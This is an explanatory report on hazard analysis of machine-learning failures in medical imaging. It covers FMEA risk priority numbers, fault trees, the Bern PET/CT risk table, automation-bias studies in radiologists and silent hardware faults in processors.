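# Hazard Analysis of Machine-Learning Failures in Medical Imaging

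## How a diagnostic model is deployed and what a hazard analysis does

Hazard analysis is the practice of listing in advance the ways a system can fail and hurt someone, ranking them, and deciding which safeguard should catch each one. It developed in military and industrial engineering and is now standard in aviation, nuclear power and medical device design. Medical physicists have had their own version for radiotherapy since 2016.

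Diagnostic imaging models are a newer subject for hazard analysis. Such a model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that developers fit to large numbers of labelled images until it can mark a suspected tumour, outline an organ or estimate the likelihood of disease. Some hospitals now run many of them. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitored 17 models built in-house for its radiology practice, which together ran more than 10,000 times a week. Each model is part of a chain of equipment, software and people, and a wrong output can start anywhere in that chain.

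### From scanner to report

During a CT scan of the abdomen, an X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the opposite side record how much radiation gets through. If the patient breathes during the scan, the organs blur in the image.

A computer then reconstructs these measurements into a stack of cross-sectional slices. The reconstruction settings determine each slice's thickness and number of pixels, and settings that suit the radiologist may not suit the model. A Mayo Clinic program that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain kept failing on scans from new photon-counting CT machines. Cook and colleagues traced the failures to thin slices and large images; the developers had built the program on scans from an older type of machine. Whenever it failed, staff had to draw the outline from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44.

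The scanner saves the slices as DICOM files (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine, the format that imaging equipment shares). Each file contains the pixels and a header, which is a list of labelled fields such as the patient's name and number, the type of scanner, the slice thickness and a description of the series. Other software later uses these fields to sort the scans, but five radiological societies warn in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that headers may be incomplete and that the names of studies and series vary a great deal. At the Mayo Clinic, a program for mapping nerve tracts dropped to zero runs a week after a change to one MRI series description, because the routing software no longer found any scans that matched.

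The files go from the scanner to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the hospital's central image store, where radiologists open them for reading. In the pipeline of *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, the PACS forwards each finished study to a server that selects the models to run. In *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment*, a router instead sends the images to the PACS and the model's server in parallel. A study can end up under the wrong patient in either layout. Returning results to the archive is also a hazard. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* that most PACS transfer data only one way, and that referring doctors may open AI results there without the training to interpret them.

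Before the model runs, a preprocessing program resizes and crops the slices and rescales the pixel values to match the form that the developers used in training. A CT file typically stores raw numbers, and the program must multiply them by one constant from the file's header and add another to get tissue densities. If the program skips that conversion, every density in the image is wrong.

The model amounts to a long series of multiplications and additions, which the hospital usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many of them at once. The processor can run out of memory and stop, or it can return a wrong number and keep running. The model often outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, and the software reports a finding if the score is above a set value called the operating threshold. Even when the scores are usable, a badly set threshold can make the software miss cancers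 or raise many false alarms.

In the last step of the cloud-based pipeline, the radiologist reviews the model's markings on the image, and a dictation macro inserts the model's numbers into the report. A radiologist who trusts the model too much will sign off on its mistakes. Stogiannos and colleagues cite studies in which wrong AI outputs led radiologists to miss more findings and raise more false alarms, and less experienced radiologists were more susceptible.

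### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves alone. Both depend on the threshold, as these invented counts for 1,000 scans illustrate, 100 of them with a tumour and 900 without:

| Operating threshold | Tumour, flagged | Tumour, missed | No tumour, flagged | No tumour, not flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
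|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 75 | 25 | 27 | 873 | 75% | 97% |

The model is the same in both rows. Raising the threshold prevents false alarms for 63 healthy patients, but the model then misses tumours in 15 more patients. Whether that is a good trade is a clinical question, because it depends on how missed tumours and needless follow-ups affect patients.

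Suppose the model and the threshold of 0.3 stay the same, but a change in the scanner or the preprocessing lowers every score by 0.3. The hospital then gets the results in the lower row, with 15 more missed tumours per 1,000 scans.

### Faults, failures, hazards and harms

Engineers distinguish between several terms that people often use interchangeably. In the glossary of Elahi (2022), *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices*, a fault is an anomalous condition of a part, a failure is the inability of something to achieve its purpose, and a failure mode is the manner in which it fails. A use error is a user's action or omission that leads to a result other than what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adds the term "error" from the dependability literature. A fault can put the system into an erroneous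 state, and this error may or may not cause a failure. For example, a worn memory chip is a fault, and a wrong pixel value that results from it is an error. If the model then misses the tumour, that is a failure, but if the pixel is in the air outside the patient, there may be no failure.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, distinguishes between hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a report that wrongly gives the all-clear. The harm is the injury itself, in this example a tumour that grows for a year without treatment. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

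Elahi notes that a failure can occur without any fault. This matters a lot for machine learning, because a model can miss a tumour even when every chip works to specification and every line of code does what its programmer intended.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. A team maps the process, goes through it step by step, and writes down how each step could fail, why, and what would follow. Each entry then gets three scores from 1 to 10: occurrence (O), severity (S) and lack of detectability (D), where a high D means that the failure is likely to go unnoticed. Their product is the risk priority number:

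RPN = O × S × D

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team turns to the highest numbers first.

*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) applies this method to AI, taking it from the radiotherapy guidance of Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. An O of 1 means that a failure occurs in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and an O of 10 means that it occurs in more than 5%. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophe. In the preprint, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022), a D of 10 means that a failure has more than a 20% chance of going undetected, whereas in the 2024 article it means that the checks catch the failure 20% of the time or less. A failure that goes undetected half the time would therefore get a 10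 under the preprint's definition and a lower score under the article's. Elahi's templates use scales from 1 to 5, which caps the RPN at 125. Because scales and definitions differ in these ways, an RPN means little outside the table it comes from.

A mislabelled scan, an example that doesn't involve AI, shows how a severe failure can rank low by RPN. *Identification of key potential infection processes and risk factors* applied FMEA to CT examinations in a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic. A technician entering the patient's details wrongly before the scan scored S = 9, O = 2 and D = 2, for an RPN of 36 and 25th place. A patient being unable to find the CT room ranked third, with an RPN of 112.5 (5 × 5 × 4.5). The study was concerned with infection, so a lost patient probably mattered more than in an ordinary year. But *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast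 radiotherapy* also gave some severe failures low RPNs. Four of its 57 failure modes had a severity above 7, and three of those were wrong-patient errors with RPNs of only 59 to 77, partly because several identity checks were already in place. The team investigated all four regardless of RPN.

Low values of O and D can make the product small even when the outcome is grave. Multiplying the scores is also questionable because they are ranks, so a severity of 8 is not twice a severity of 4. Mercolli and colleagues ask in the preprint whether it is meaningful to multiply the three scores at all.

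Task Group 100 treats a failure mode as high-risk if its RPN is in the top quarter or its severity is 8 or more. The car industry has gone further and replaced the RPN with a look-up table, "action priority", that weights severity most and detectability least. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, tried both methods on 63 failure modes scored by nine physicists from different Ontario cancer centres. With scores that leaned towards severity, the Task Group 100 rule selected 30 modes, and the look-up table selected seven of those 30. The shorter list is easier to act on, but it did not include a collision between the machine and the patient, which had a severity of 9.

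The physicists found it harder to agree on detectability (D) than on occurrence or severity, even after discussion, partly because D depends on which checks the scorer assumes are in place. Mercolli and colleagues leave existing safeguards out of the first round to avoid biasing it, whereas the Ontario group included the routine ones. The risk from a diagnostic model depends heavily on whether anyone would notice a wrong output, so a D score is nearly useless without a statement of the assumed checks.

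### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, the analyst instead works backward from the harmful outcome to its causes, joining them with "and" gates where several must occur together and "or" gates where any one is enough.

In the fault tree for the mislabelled scan, the top event is a doctor treating a patient based on someone else's images. Below it is an "and" gate, because the scan must carry the wrong name and everyone downstream must fail to notice. The wrong name has an "or" gate beneath it, because the technician could mistype the number, pick the wrong line from the day's list, or scan the wrong wristband. The failure to notice has another "and" gate, because the radiologist and the treating doctor must both overlook the mismatch with the patient's earlier scans.

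Suppose the three slips together mislabel one scan in 1,000, and each of the two later checks misses one error in ten. The outcome at the top of the tree then happens once in 100,000 scans (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1), or once in 10,000 with only one check. Mercolli and colleagues therefore regard "and" gates as a safety feature and would start quality assurance at the "or" gates, where a single event can pass up the tree. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* similarly describes most mitigations as adding one more required event to a cut set, a combination of basic events that suffices for the outcome.

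Multiplying the checks' failure probabilities is valid only if the checks fail independently. If the radiologist and the treating doctor both confirm the patient's identity by reading the name in the DICOM header, and the technician entered the wrong name there, both checks will miss the error.

### Three causes of a faulty prediction

Mercolli and colleagues applied this procedure to an AI system and reduced the causes of a faulty prediction to three. A hardware fault is a temporary or permanent defect in the equipment that stores, moves or computes the data. A non-robust model is one whose output changes wrongly when a valid image changes in ways that should not matter, such as in noise or contrast. They scored this cause as by far the most serious. An improper input is an image outside the model's intended use: the wrong body part, an unreadable picture, or no picture at all.

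The causes can overlap. If one element in the CT scanner's detector starts to fail, that is a hardware fault. The reconstruction turns the bad readings into a ring across the slice, so the model receives a damaged image, which looks like an improper input. If the ring is faint enough that a radiologist would disregard it, but the model reports a lesion, the failure also counts against the model's robustness. *Planning for Mistakes* has a similar case in its running example of a driverless train, where the door-monitoring system can miss a passenger because the model errs, the camera breaks or the light is poor.

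Even within the Bern work, the boundary between input and model failures varies. The fault tree has two branches for a wrong output, input problems and model problems, and puts random variation in image acquisition under the input. The preprint's FMEA puts the same variation under the non-robust model.

The intended use determines whether a scan the model cannot handle is a legitimate or an improper input. After the trouble with photon-counting CT, the Mayo Clinic changed its routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. Scans that had been legitimate inputs then became improper ones, and the remedy for any that still got through was a better filter. In practice, an analyst should record both where the trouble began and the form in which it reached the model, because different people repair the detector and check incoming images.

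### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineering has long distinguished random hardware faults from systematic errors, and FMEA's occurrence score is best suited to random faults. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a train's steel axle. Engineers can estimate how likely an axle is to break at a given age and level of corrosion, though they can't predict the day it will happen, and each break is largely independent of the others. This independence makes a spare useful. If one of two cameras at a train door fails, the other takes over.

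A software bug produces the same wrong result each time the same input triggers it, and a second copy of the program fails along with the first. Trained models mostly behave the same way in use. The same image gives the same output, so running a scan through the model twice, or through two copies of it, does not help catch errors. Separate models trained on the same data also tend to share mistakes.

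The errors also cluster in certain kinds of cases. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, list a melanoma classifier that could be swayed by surgical ink on the skin and a pneumonia detector that did poorly on chest X-rays from other sites. Average accuracy hides such clusters. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical train detector that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently misses wheelchair users.

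This makes the occurrence score hard to set. Burton defines a measured failure rate as the number of inputs on which the model breaks its safety requirements, divided by all the inputs that meet the stated conditions of use. The rate applies to a clinic only if the test inputs resemble the clinic's. Suppose a model fails on every image with ink on the skin and on no others. In a general practice where one image in 20,000 has ink, the failure rate is 0.005% and O is 1. In a surgical clinic where one image in ten has ink, the rate is 10% and O is 10. The model is the same in both places and the score differs only because the patients do, whereas wear raises a part's score by making the part itself more likely to fail.

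Failures also differ in how they are detected. Cook and colleagues distinguish technical failures, in which the program crashes and triggers an automatic alert, from algorithmic failures, in which the program finishes normally but its output is useless for diagnosis. A person has to look at the image to catch an algorithmic failure.

A random failure can also become systematic. The detector element in the CT scanner fails at an unpredictable time, but after that it can leave the same ring on successive scans. A model that scores such rings as lesions will then keep raising the same false alarm until someone replaces the element.

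## A risk table for AI-assisted PET/CT reading in Bern

Mercolli and colleagues, of the nuclear medicine department at Bern's university hospital, include the three causes of a faulty prediction in a worked example. The example is not tied to a particular product or group of patients, but they suggest thinking of a cancer patient who has a PET/CT scan. The PET images show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, and many tumours take up more of it than the surrounding tissue. The CT images show the anatomy.

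The workflow has three steps. Staff scan the patient and reconstruct the images, an AI system marks lesions or outlines organs, and a physician or a board of physicians interprets the result and decides on treatment. The AI never acts on the patient directly. Mercolli and colleagues leave out the patient's referral and the operation of the scanner, and score only the last two steps:

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
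|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Faulty data transfer | Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| AI system | Faulty data transfer | Wrong data format | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| AI system | Faulty model prediction | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| AI system | Faulty model prediction | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| AI system | Faulty model prediction | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
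| Physicians | Faulty data interpretation | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Physicians | Faulty data interpretation | Suboptimal reading conditions | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| Physicians | Faulty data interpretation | Faulty AI output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| Physicians | Wrong treatment decision | Insufficient decision support | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Physicians | Wrong treatment decision | Miscommunication | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
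| Physicians | Wrong treatment | Faulty prescription | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| Physicians | Wrong treatment | Faulty treatment application | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |

Mercolli and colleagues score the three rows on faulty predictions 1 for both O and D because they consider hardware failures rare and almost certain to attract attention. They set S at 5 because a failure could cause a major delay in treatment. This reasoning applies better to a machine that stops working than to one that keeps running and gives a wrong result.

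For the non-robust model, Mercolli and colleagues reason that a clinic that knows nothing about a model's robustness, certification or inner workings has to assume that the model is vulnerable and unreliable. They still keep occurrence (O) at 3, because they expect no malicious attacks and assume that the images look the way the model expects. Severity (S) is 8 because the AI could overlook tumours and the physicians could then choose the wrong treatment. Detection (D) is 10 because the error could go unnoticed. In the preprint, they specify that in this scenario the treatment decision goes ahead without an experienced specialist reviewing the images.

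Improper inputs get an O of 2 on the assumption that the data pipeline is sound and would never, for example, send an MR image to a model built for PET/CT. S is 5, and D is only 3 because Mercolli and colleagues expect the output to look wrong. Someone has to look at the output to notice this, but the preprint gives the non-robust model a D of 10 because no specialist does. The non-robust model's RPN is eight times that of improper inputs, and D contributes more to this gap than O or S does, so part of the gap may come from assuming that someone checks the output in one case but not in the other.

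### Checking the scores against Task Group 100's scale

The scores refer to a scale that Task Group 100 drew up for radiotherapy:

| Score | O: how often the failure occurs | S: effect on the patient | D: share of failures that go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | No effect | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | Inconvenience | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.05% | Inconvenience | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.1% | Minor dose error, suboptimal plan | 1% |
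| 5 | under 0.2% | Limited toxicity or tumour underdose | 2% |
| 6 | under 0.5% | Limited toxicity or tumour underdose | 5% |
| 7 | under 1% | Potentially serious toxicity or tumour underdose | 10% |
| 8 | under 2% | Potentially serious toxicity or tumour underdose | 15% |
| 9 | under 5% | Possibly very serious toxicity or tumour underdose | 20% |
| 10 | over 5% | Catastrophic | over 20% |

The AAPM, the physicists' association behind Task Group 100, describes O and D as quantitative and S as qualitative. The severity levels also refer to radiation doses, so a diagnostic team has to adapt them. An 8 seems reasonable for a missed tumour. A broken processor that postpones treatment by a day would be an inconvenience, rated 2 or 3. Only a delay long enough for the disease to progress would justify the 5 in the Bern table.

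The preprint, the article and Task Group 100's table use the same O scale. The preprint's D scale also matches Task Group 100's, but the article's differs at both ends. Besides defining a 10 differently, the article requires a detection probability of only 0.99% or more for a 1, where Task Group 100's table implies 99.99%. Both differences look like mistakes made while rewording a scale of undetected failures as one of detected failures. The preprint and the article give identical scores, so it is safest to assume that the scores follow Task Group 100.

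On that reading, one row is inconsistent with the others. The five causes in the AI step add up to at most 0.19% of scans (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.02). Faulty outputs can't mislead physicians more often than they occur, so "faulty AI output" in the physicians' step should have an O of 5 or less, but the table lists 6. Mercolli and colleagues don't explain the scores for the physicians' step, and they warn in the preprint against using any of the values as a reference for a real FMEA. A team doing a real FMEA would need to reconcile such rows, since O for one step often depends on what got through the step before.

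### The claim that an unreliable model can be part of a safe workflow

The top event of the Bern fault tree is a wrong treatment. An "or" gate below it joins two possible causes, a wrong prescription and the wrong administration of a correct one. The wrong prescription has an "and" gate below it, because it requires both a faulty AI output and the physicians' failure to recognise the error.

This tree is simplified. The risk table also lists human error, poor reading conditions and miscommunication, any of which can lead to a wrong treatment even when the AI is right. The "and" gate therefore covers only the AI's contribution.

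Mercolli and colleagues conclude from that gate that even an unreliable AI system can be part of a safe workflow. A clinic could in principle direct all its quality assurance at the physicians' decision and make sure that they recognise every faulty output. The team would then lower D for the AI in a second round of scoring. Mercolli and colleagues suggest better training for clinicians, a second signature on decisions and enough time to read the images.

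Their precedent is proton therapy. A proton accelerator has many parts that can fail, and many facilities are one-off prototypes built with research institutes, some of them with uncertified equipment or software. The clinic takes full responsibility and relies on its own checks. The comparison is imperfect because a physician who reads a scan with the AI's marks already on it is a less independent check than the physicists who measure an accelerator's dose. The physicists use separate instruments, and the beam has no influence on how carefully they read them.

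Suppose the model gives a faulty output on 5% of scans and physicians miss 20% of these errors. Then 1% of scans (0.05 × 0.2) lead to a wrong prescription. If seeing the AI's suggestion makes physicians less careful, so that they miss 60% of its errors, the figure rises to 3%, even though the model is no worse. With the O of 3 from the Bern table, which stands for 0.05% of scans, the results would be 1 and 3 in 10,000.

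Multiplying the two probabilities is therefore correct only if the second is the rate at which physicians miss lesions on scans where the AI is wrong, measured while they can see its output, rather than their miss rate when they read alone.

### How often readers catch a wrong output

Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in several fields, including medical diagnosis, and adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

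In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

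These large drops don't correspond directly to missed cancers, because a rating can be wrong by one category without changing what happens to the patient. The review also cautions that the experiment used no real AI, so it measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI.

A mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, gives a closer estimate of the miss rate required for the fault tree. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer. Their median miss rate therefore rose from 29% to 61%, which happens to be close to the invented 60% above. The readers also looked at these images less thoroughly, with fewer and shorter fixations.

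False marks did less damage. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the radiologists maintained good specificity when the AI flagged something harmless, and advises its readers not to treat the absence of a mark as a negative result. The difference makes sense because a radiologist can examine and reject a false mark, but nothing prompts a second look at an unmarked lesion. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammography reading, recommends setting the AI's operating threshold with this difference in mind. A lower threshold would mean fewer unmarked lesions but more false marks for the radiologist to dismiss.

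Inexperienced readers, however, aren't good at dismissing false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without a commercial AI product. Half of the scans had at least one false mark. The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the marked spot in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with the false mark. They recommended a follow-up MRI nine times without the AI and 21 times with it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings either way. Two radiologists said that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted, so an AI error may affect the patient even when the radiologist catches it.

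The AI also raised the inexperienced readers' sensitivity from 69% to 100%, but an assistant can improve the average reading and still make its own mistakes harder to catch.

*Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow* (Frood, Willaime and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study to the Bern example. Three trainees, three junior consultants and three senior consultants from three British centres read 15 PET/CT scans of lymphoma patients. Six weeks later they reread the scans with outlines of the suspected disease, which the research team had prepared by hand. Five scans had correct outlines, five had extra outlines around harmless areas such as the bowel or the tonsils, and five had outlines that left out some of the disease.

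The trainees overlooked three of 15 omissions in their reports, and the consultants none of 29. False outlines misled the trainees twice in 15 readings, the junior consultants twice in 14 and the senior consultants once in 15. Overall report quality did not differ significantly between the two sessions. Frood and colleagues say in their discussion that AI assistance never adversely influenced a reader, which is hard to reconcile with the eight affected reports in their results. The team included staff of Mirada Medical, which makes the software.

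The consultants' perfect record is also limited evidence of their accuracy. Zero misses in 29 readings would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 10% even if the readings were independent, and they were not, because six people read the same five scans.

Still, a miss rate of zero to 20% is far below 61%. Reading time may explain part of the difference. The lymphoma readers spent a median of 13.3 minutes on each scan when they had the outlines, while AuntMinnie reports 25 to 34 seconds for a mammogram, depending on the number of AI marks. Lymphoma also tends to stand out on PET, so an omitted lesion may be easier to find than a faint mass in a breast. If so, the Bern team chose an example that favours its argument.

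### Shared difficulty and distrust

A reader may agree with a wrong AI output for reasons other than automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The AI's diagnosis was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%), and the pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those 120, so 78% of the AI's errors passed through the "and" gate.

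In 81 of those 93 cases, though, the diagnosis without AI had also been wrong, and only 12 went from right to wrong. At most 39 of the 120 cases can have had a correct unassisted diagnosis (120 − 81), so the pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis in at least 31% of the cases where they had made one (12 of 39). That is a substantial bias, but most of the errors occurred because the cases were hard for both people and AI. Overall, the assistance helped much more often than it harmed, changing 477 diagnoses from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong.

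The fault tree uses only the 78% figure, but the choice of remedy depends on the reason for it. Training or a different interface could reduce automation bias. If a case is hard for everyone, a second reader with the same images may well make the same mistake, so the clinic needs other information, such as a further test.

Breast screening shows directly how second readers perform, because two people normally read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, replaced the first reader with an AI in half of the readings. Four radiologists then reviewed mammograms of 220 women, which included 95 cancers. In 52 readings the first reader, human or AI, had missed a cancer. The second reader found it in 20 of these and also missed it in the other 32 (62%).

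In this experiment the radiologists trusted the AI less than they trusted their colleagues. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from the AI, and their correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when they knew whether a person or the AI had done the first reading. Most of the extra corrections were of false alarms, which the AI produced more often than the human readers. The radiologists had received a summary of the AI's performance and typical mistakes beforehand, which probably helped.

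Readers can also make the opposite error and distrust the AI when it is right. The second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five societies, calls this tendency algorithmic aversion and notes that recent studies question whether readers and AI will catch each other's errors.

One proposed remedy is a model that withholds its output when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on their own, 50% with an inaccurate AI and 55% when the AI could abstain. Abstaining therefore recovered less than half of the loss. It brought unnecessary treatment almost back to the unaided level but increased false negatives. Clinicians may take a missing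 output as a sign that nothing is wrong, much as the radiologists did with unmarked mammograms.

### What the reading experiments do to the D score

In the second round of a hazard analysis, the Bern team would lower D for the non-robust model because a physician checks its output. But on Task Group 100's scale, D is 10 whenever more than 20% of failures go unnoticed. A physician who misses 61% of the AI's errors therefore leaves D at 10 and the RPN at 240, even though the patient is better off than with no check. Under the article's definition of a 10, the same check would lower D, so two clinics with the same staff and model could disagree on whether the check had reduced the risk.

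For the consultants in the lymphoma experiment, a cautious team could assume a miss rate of 10%, which gives a D of 7 and an RPN of 168 (3 × 8 × 7). This is a modest improvement, and it applies to experienced readers with plenty of time. An unreliable model can in principle be part of a safe workflow, but whether this holds in a particular clinic depends on a miss rate that few clinics have measured.

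The preprint is more cautious than the article on this point. In it, Mercolli and colleagues add that the physician would be the only step preventing an AI failure from becoming a hazard to the patient, and that a single measure may not be enough if the risk is high. They recommend several barriers in both versions. The second signature they suggest would be such a barrier, provided the second physician doesn't simply start from the first one's reading.

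*Augmentation or erosion?* and the other work on experience also suggest that a trainee's check of an AI output should count for less than a consultant's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. The 38 cases are 7% of all assessments, including those with good advice, so this figure can't serve as a miss rate for D. A team that looked up 7% on Task Group 100's scale would get a D of about 7, but that score would be based on the wrong denominator.

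### What vendors and clinics owe each other

Mercolli and colleagues think that vendors and users share responsibility for an AI system's robustness. They want vendors to document how they assessed robustness and to state a threat model, which is a list of the conditions under which the assessment holds. It should specify the kinds of disturbance the vendor considered, their maximum size and, for a deliberate attack, the attacker's goal and knowledge of the model. Without such limits a claim of robustness has no definite meaning, because there is always some input that breaks the model. Vendors should also share the risk evaluations behind their European or American approvals, because users who don't have them must assume the worst.

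The clinic is responsible for including the AI in its own quality management, as it would a radiotherapy machine. Mercolli and colleagues recommend regular in-house tests, independent of the vendor, using a range of images, including corrupted, random and deliberately altered ones. In the preprint, they add that clinics could also use such a test set to check whether a software update has changed the model's behaviour.

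A clinic's scores for the AI depend on what it knows about the software. If the software is a certified medical device, the clinic may assign it a low O. A clinic with enough expertise can test the software and derive the scores from the results. If the software is a black box that the clinic can't assess, the clinic should give the AI a high RPN and concentrate on the other steps. Mercolli and colleagues expect many smaller centres to be in this position.

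The advice on certified devices is the least convincing. Mercolli and colleagues point out that vendors' risk assessments are generally not public, and they say that certification bodies often don't check them, so they want users to understand the risks before assigning a low O. A certificate that nobody at the clinic can examine is weak evidence that a model fails in fewer than one case in 2,000.

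Mercolli and colleagues don't require a model to be interpretable, meaning that people can follow how it reaches its output, though some researchers consider this essential in medicine. They regard interpretability as one of several ways to lower O and S, and warn that methods for explaining a model's output can themselves be vulnerable to altered images. Their method also doesn't exclude an AI that acts on patients without a physician. Such a system would start with high S and D scores, and the clinic would have to lower them by other means.

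The vendor's robustness tests and the clinic's test images both measure how often the model fails (O), but neither measures how often physicians notice. To measure that, a clinic would have to run an experiment similar to the lymphoma one, planting known errors among AI outputs that its own staff read outside patient care. Showing a low miss rate would take many cases. Even if readers catch every planted error, supporting a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence takes about 30 cases, a rate below 1% (a D of 4) takes about 300, and a D of 2 takes 1,500.

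### Weaknesses of the risk priority number

In most clinics O, S and D are expert guesses. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* counts it as an advantage that a team can do such an analysis while a technology is still in development, without years of experience with it. However, the team then has few data to base the scores on. Mercolli and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective, that the RPN is uncertain and may vary widely, and that a full analysis of a complex workflow takes a lot of time.

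Multiplying the scores magnifies small disagreements between experts. If each of the experts' scores for the non-robust model could be off by one in either direction, its RPN could range from 126 (2 × 7 × 9) to 360 (4 × 9 × 10). The lower value is barely above the 120 for human error.

The steps between the ranks are also very uneven. On Task Group 100's scale, going from a D of 1 to a D of 2 means 20 times as many unnoticed failures, while going from 8 to 9 means a third more. The effect is visible if one converts the O and D scores in the Bern table back into percentages and multiplies them:

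| Cause | RPN | Unnoticed failures per million scans |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust model | 240 | more than 100 |
| Human error | 120 | 5 |
| Improper input | 30 | 1 |
| Network failure | 16 | 0.1 |
| Hardware failure | 5 | 0.01 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the gaps differ in size. The non-robust model's RPN is twice that of human error, but its unnoticed failures are more than 20 times as frequent. Its RPN is 48 times that of hardware failures, and its unnoticed failures are more than 10,000 times as frequent. If someone found that hardware failures usually go unnoticed and changed their D from 1 to 10, their RPN would rise only to 50, although the share of hardware failures that go unnoticed would have increased at least 2,000-fold.

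In other cases, failures with equal RPNs carry unequal risks. With an S of 10, the RPN is 60 whether O is 6 and D is 1 or O is 1 and D is 6, but the percentages work out to 0.5 unnoticed failures per million in the first case and 5 per million in the second. Equal RPNs can also hide differences in severity. The faulty prescription in the Bern table has an S of 10, for a catastrophe, and an RPN of 40. An inconvenience with an S of 2, an O of 5 and a D of 4 has the same RPN.

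The possible RPNs are also unevenly spaced, which Mercolli and colleagues mention but do not discuss in detail. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are products of three scores, and they are further apart towards the top. The two highest are 900 and 1,000, so changing one score by one point can change the RPN by 100, while near the bottom of the range it may change the RPN by only one.

Teams can partly protect themselves by using more than one method. For *Systematizing the risk management process in clinical radiotherapy practice*, up to nine German medical physicists met weekly for three years to develop recommendations for radiotherapy departments. They assessed breast radiotherapy using the RPN, action priority and a risk matrix, a grid that combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A clinic that has measured how often its model fails and how often its physicians notice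 can multiply those two rates directly, without first converting them to ranks.

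## Hardware faults: a changed bit in the memory of a graphics processor

Hardware failure has the lowest RPN in the Bern table, 5, because Mercolli and colleagues expect staff to notice almost every case. Staff would notice a crash because the AI produces nothing, and the physician either waits or reads the scan without it. But a fault can also change a single number in the processor's memory without stopping the program, and the AI then returns a result that looks like any other. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta and Google both reported in 2021 that some processors in their data centres were returning wrong results without any error message. Those were general-purpose processors, not the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run imaging models.

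### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

A transient fault happens once and leaves no physical damage. The typical example is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. *TreeFI* (2026), which proposes a way to test neural networks against such faults, names radiation and electrical noise as causes. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) adds temperature changes. An intermittent fault comes and goes, for example when a weak memory cell fails only while the processor is hot. A permanent fault remains until someone replaces the part.

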